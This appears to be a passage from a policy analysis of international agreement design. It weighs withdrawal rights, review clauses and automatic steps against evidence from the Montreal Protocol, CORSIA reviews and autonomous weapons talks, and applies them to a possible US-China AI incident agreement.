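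The right to leave also limits what state A risks by signing. State A can give notice six months before the threshold falls, having gained 3 a year for two years. On these figures, it has no reason to refuse the second version outright but good reason to hold out for the fixed one, which would be worth 3 a year indefinitely. Whether the clause stays in the agreement then depends on whether state B would prefer the fixed version to no agreement.

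The historical evidence on this objection is mixed. The United States and the European Community signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol despite its automatic 50 per cent cut, but their large shares of consumption gave them extra weight in any vote to change it. In a two-party agreement, neither side can outvote the other, so the nearest equivalent to that extra weight is easy withdrawal.

The weapons talks are less encouraging. Russia and the United States could have declined to join a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but they still opposed a mandate to negotiate one, perhaps because a treaty that most countries had joined would put pressure on the rest. Weak wording may be needed to win their consent, as "where appropriate" probably was for some European governments.

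### Do clauses do anything that political will would not?

Bélanger and Morin found a link between amendment clauses and amendments, but it may only reflect what the drafters wanted from the start. If so, negotiators gain nothing by arguing over review dates.

Two reviews of CORSIA help to test this. In 2025 ICAO's Council reported that implementation was on track. Its review focused on the supply and price of fuels and credits, and the Assembly left the offsetting formula unchanged. The following July the European Commission applied the directive's tests and found that the scheme fell short, GreenAir News reported. The ICAO review had no standard to apply and no set consequence for a bad result. But the EU was also keener on strict rules from the start, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the clause from that of politics.

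The EU's experience is better evidence, because the 2023 clause forced an official finding on CORSIA while airlines and six governments were defending the existing arrangement. But the clause did not secure the full extension, and it may still lead to no extension.

A review clause can also fail completely. At the weapons convention's review conference in November, procedural disagreements prevented governments from reviewing how the convention was being carried out, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Requiring governments to meet achieves little if any one of them can block the agenda.

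The most useful test would be an automatic step that took effect after a government had turned against it. The Montreal Protocol does not provide this test because the parties replaced its automatic 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out eight years before the cut was due. Nobody knows whether a reluctant government would have complied with the cut, voted to cancel it or left the treaty.

If negotiators of an AI incident agreement could get only one of the five clauses in the second version, they should probably choose the one protecting stricter rules. That clause lets either government act alone, while a review date requires both to cooperate again later. It may also be the easiest to get, because Washington would not want an incident agreement to forbid its chip controls, and Beijing would want to keep its own freedom to respond.
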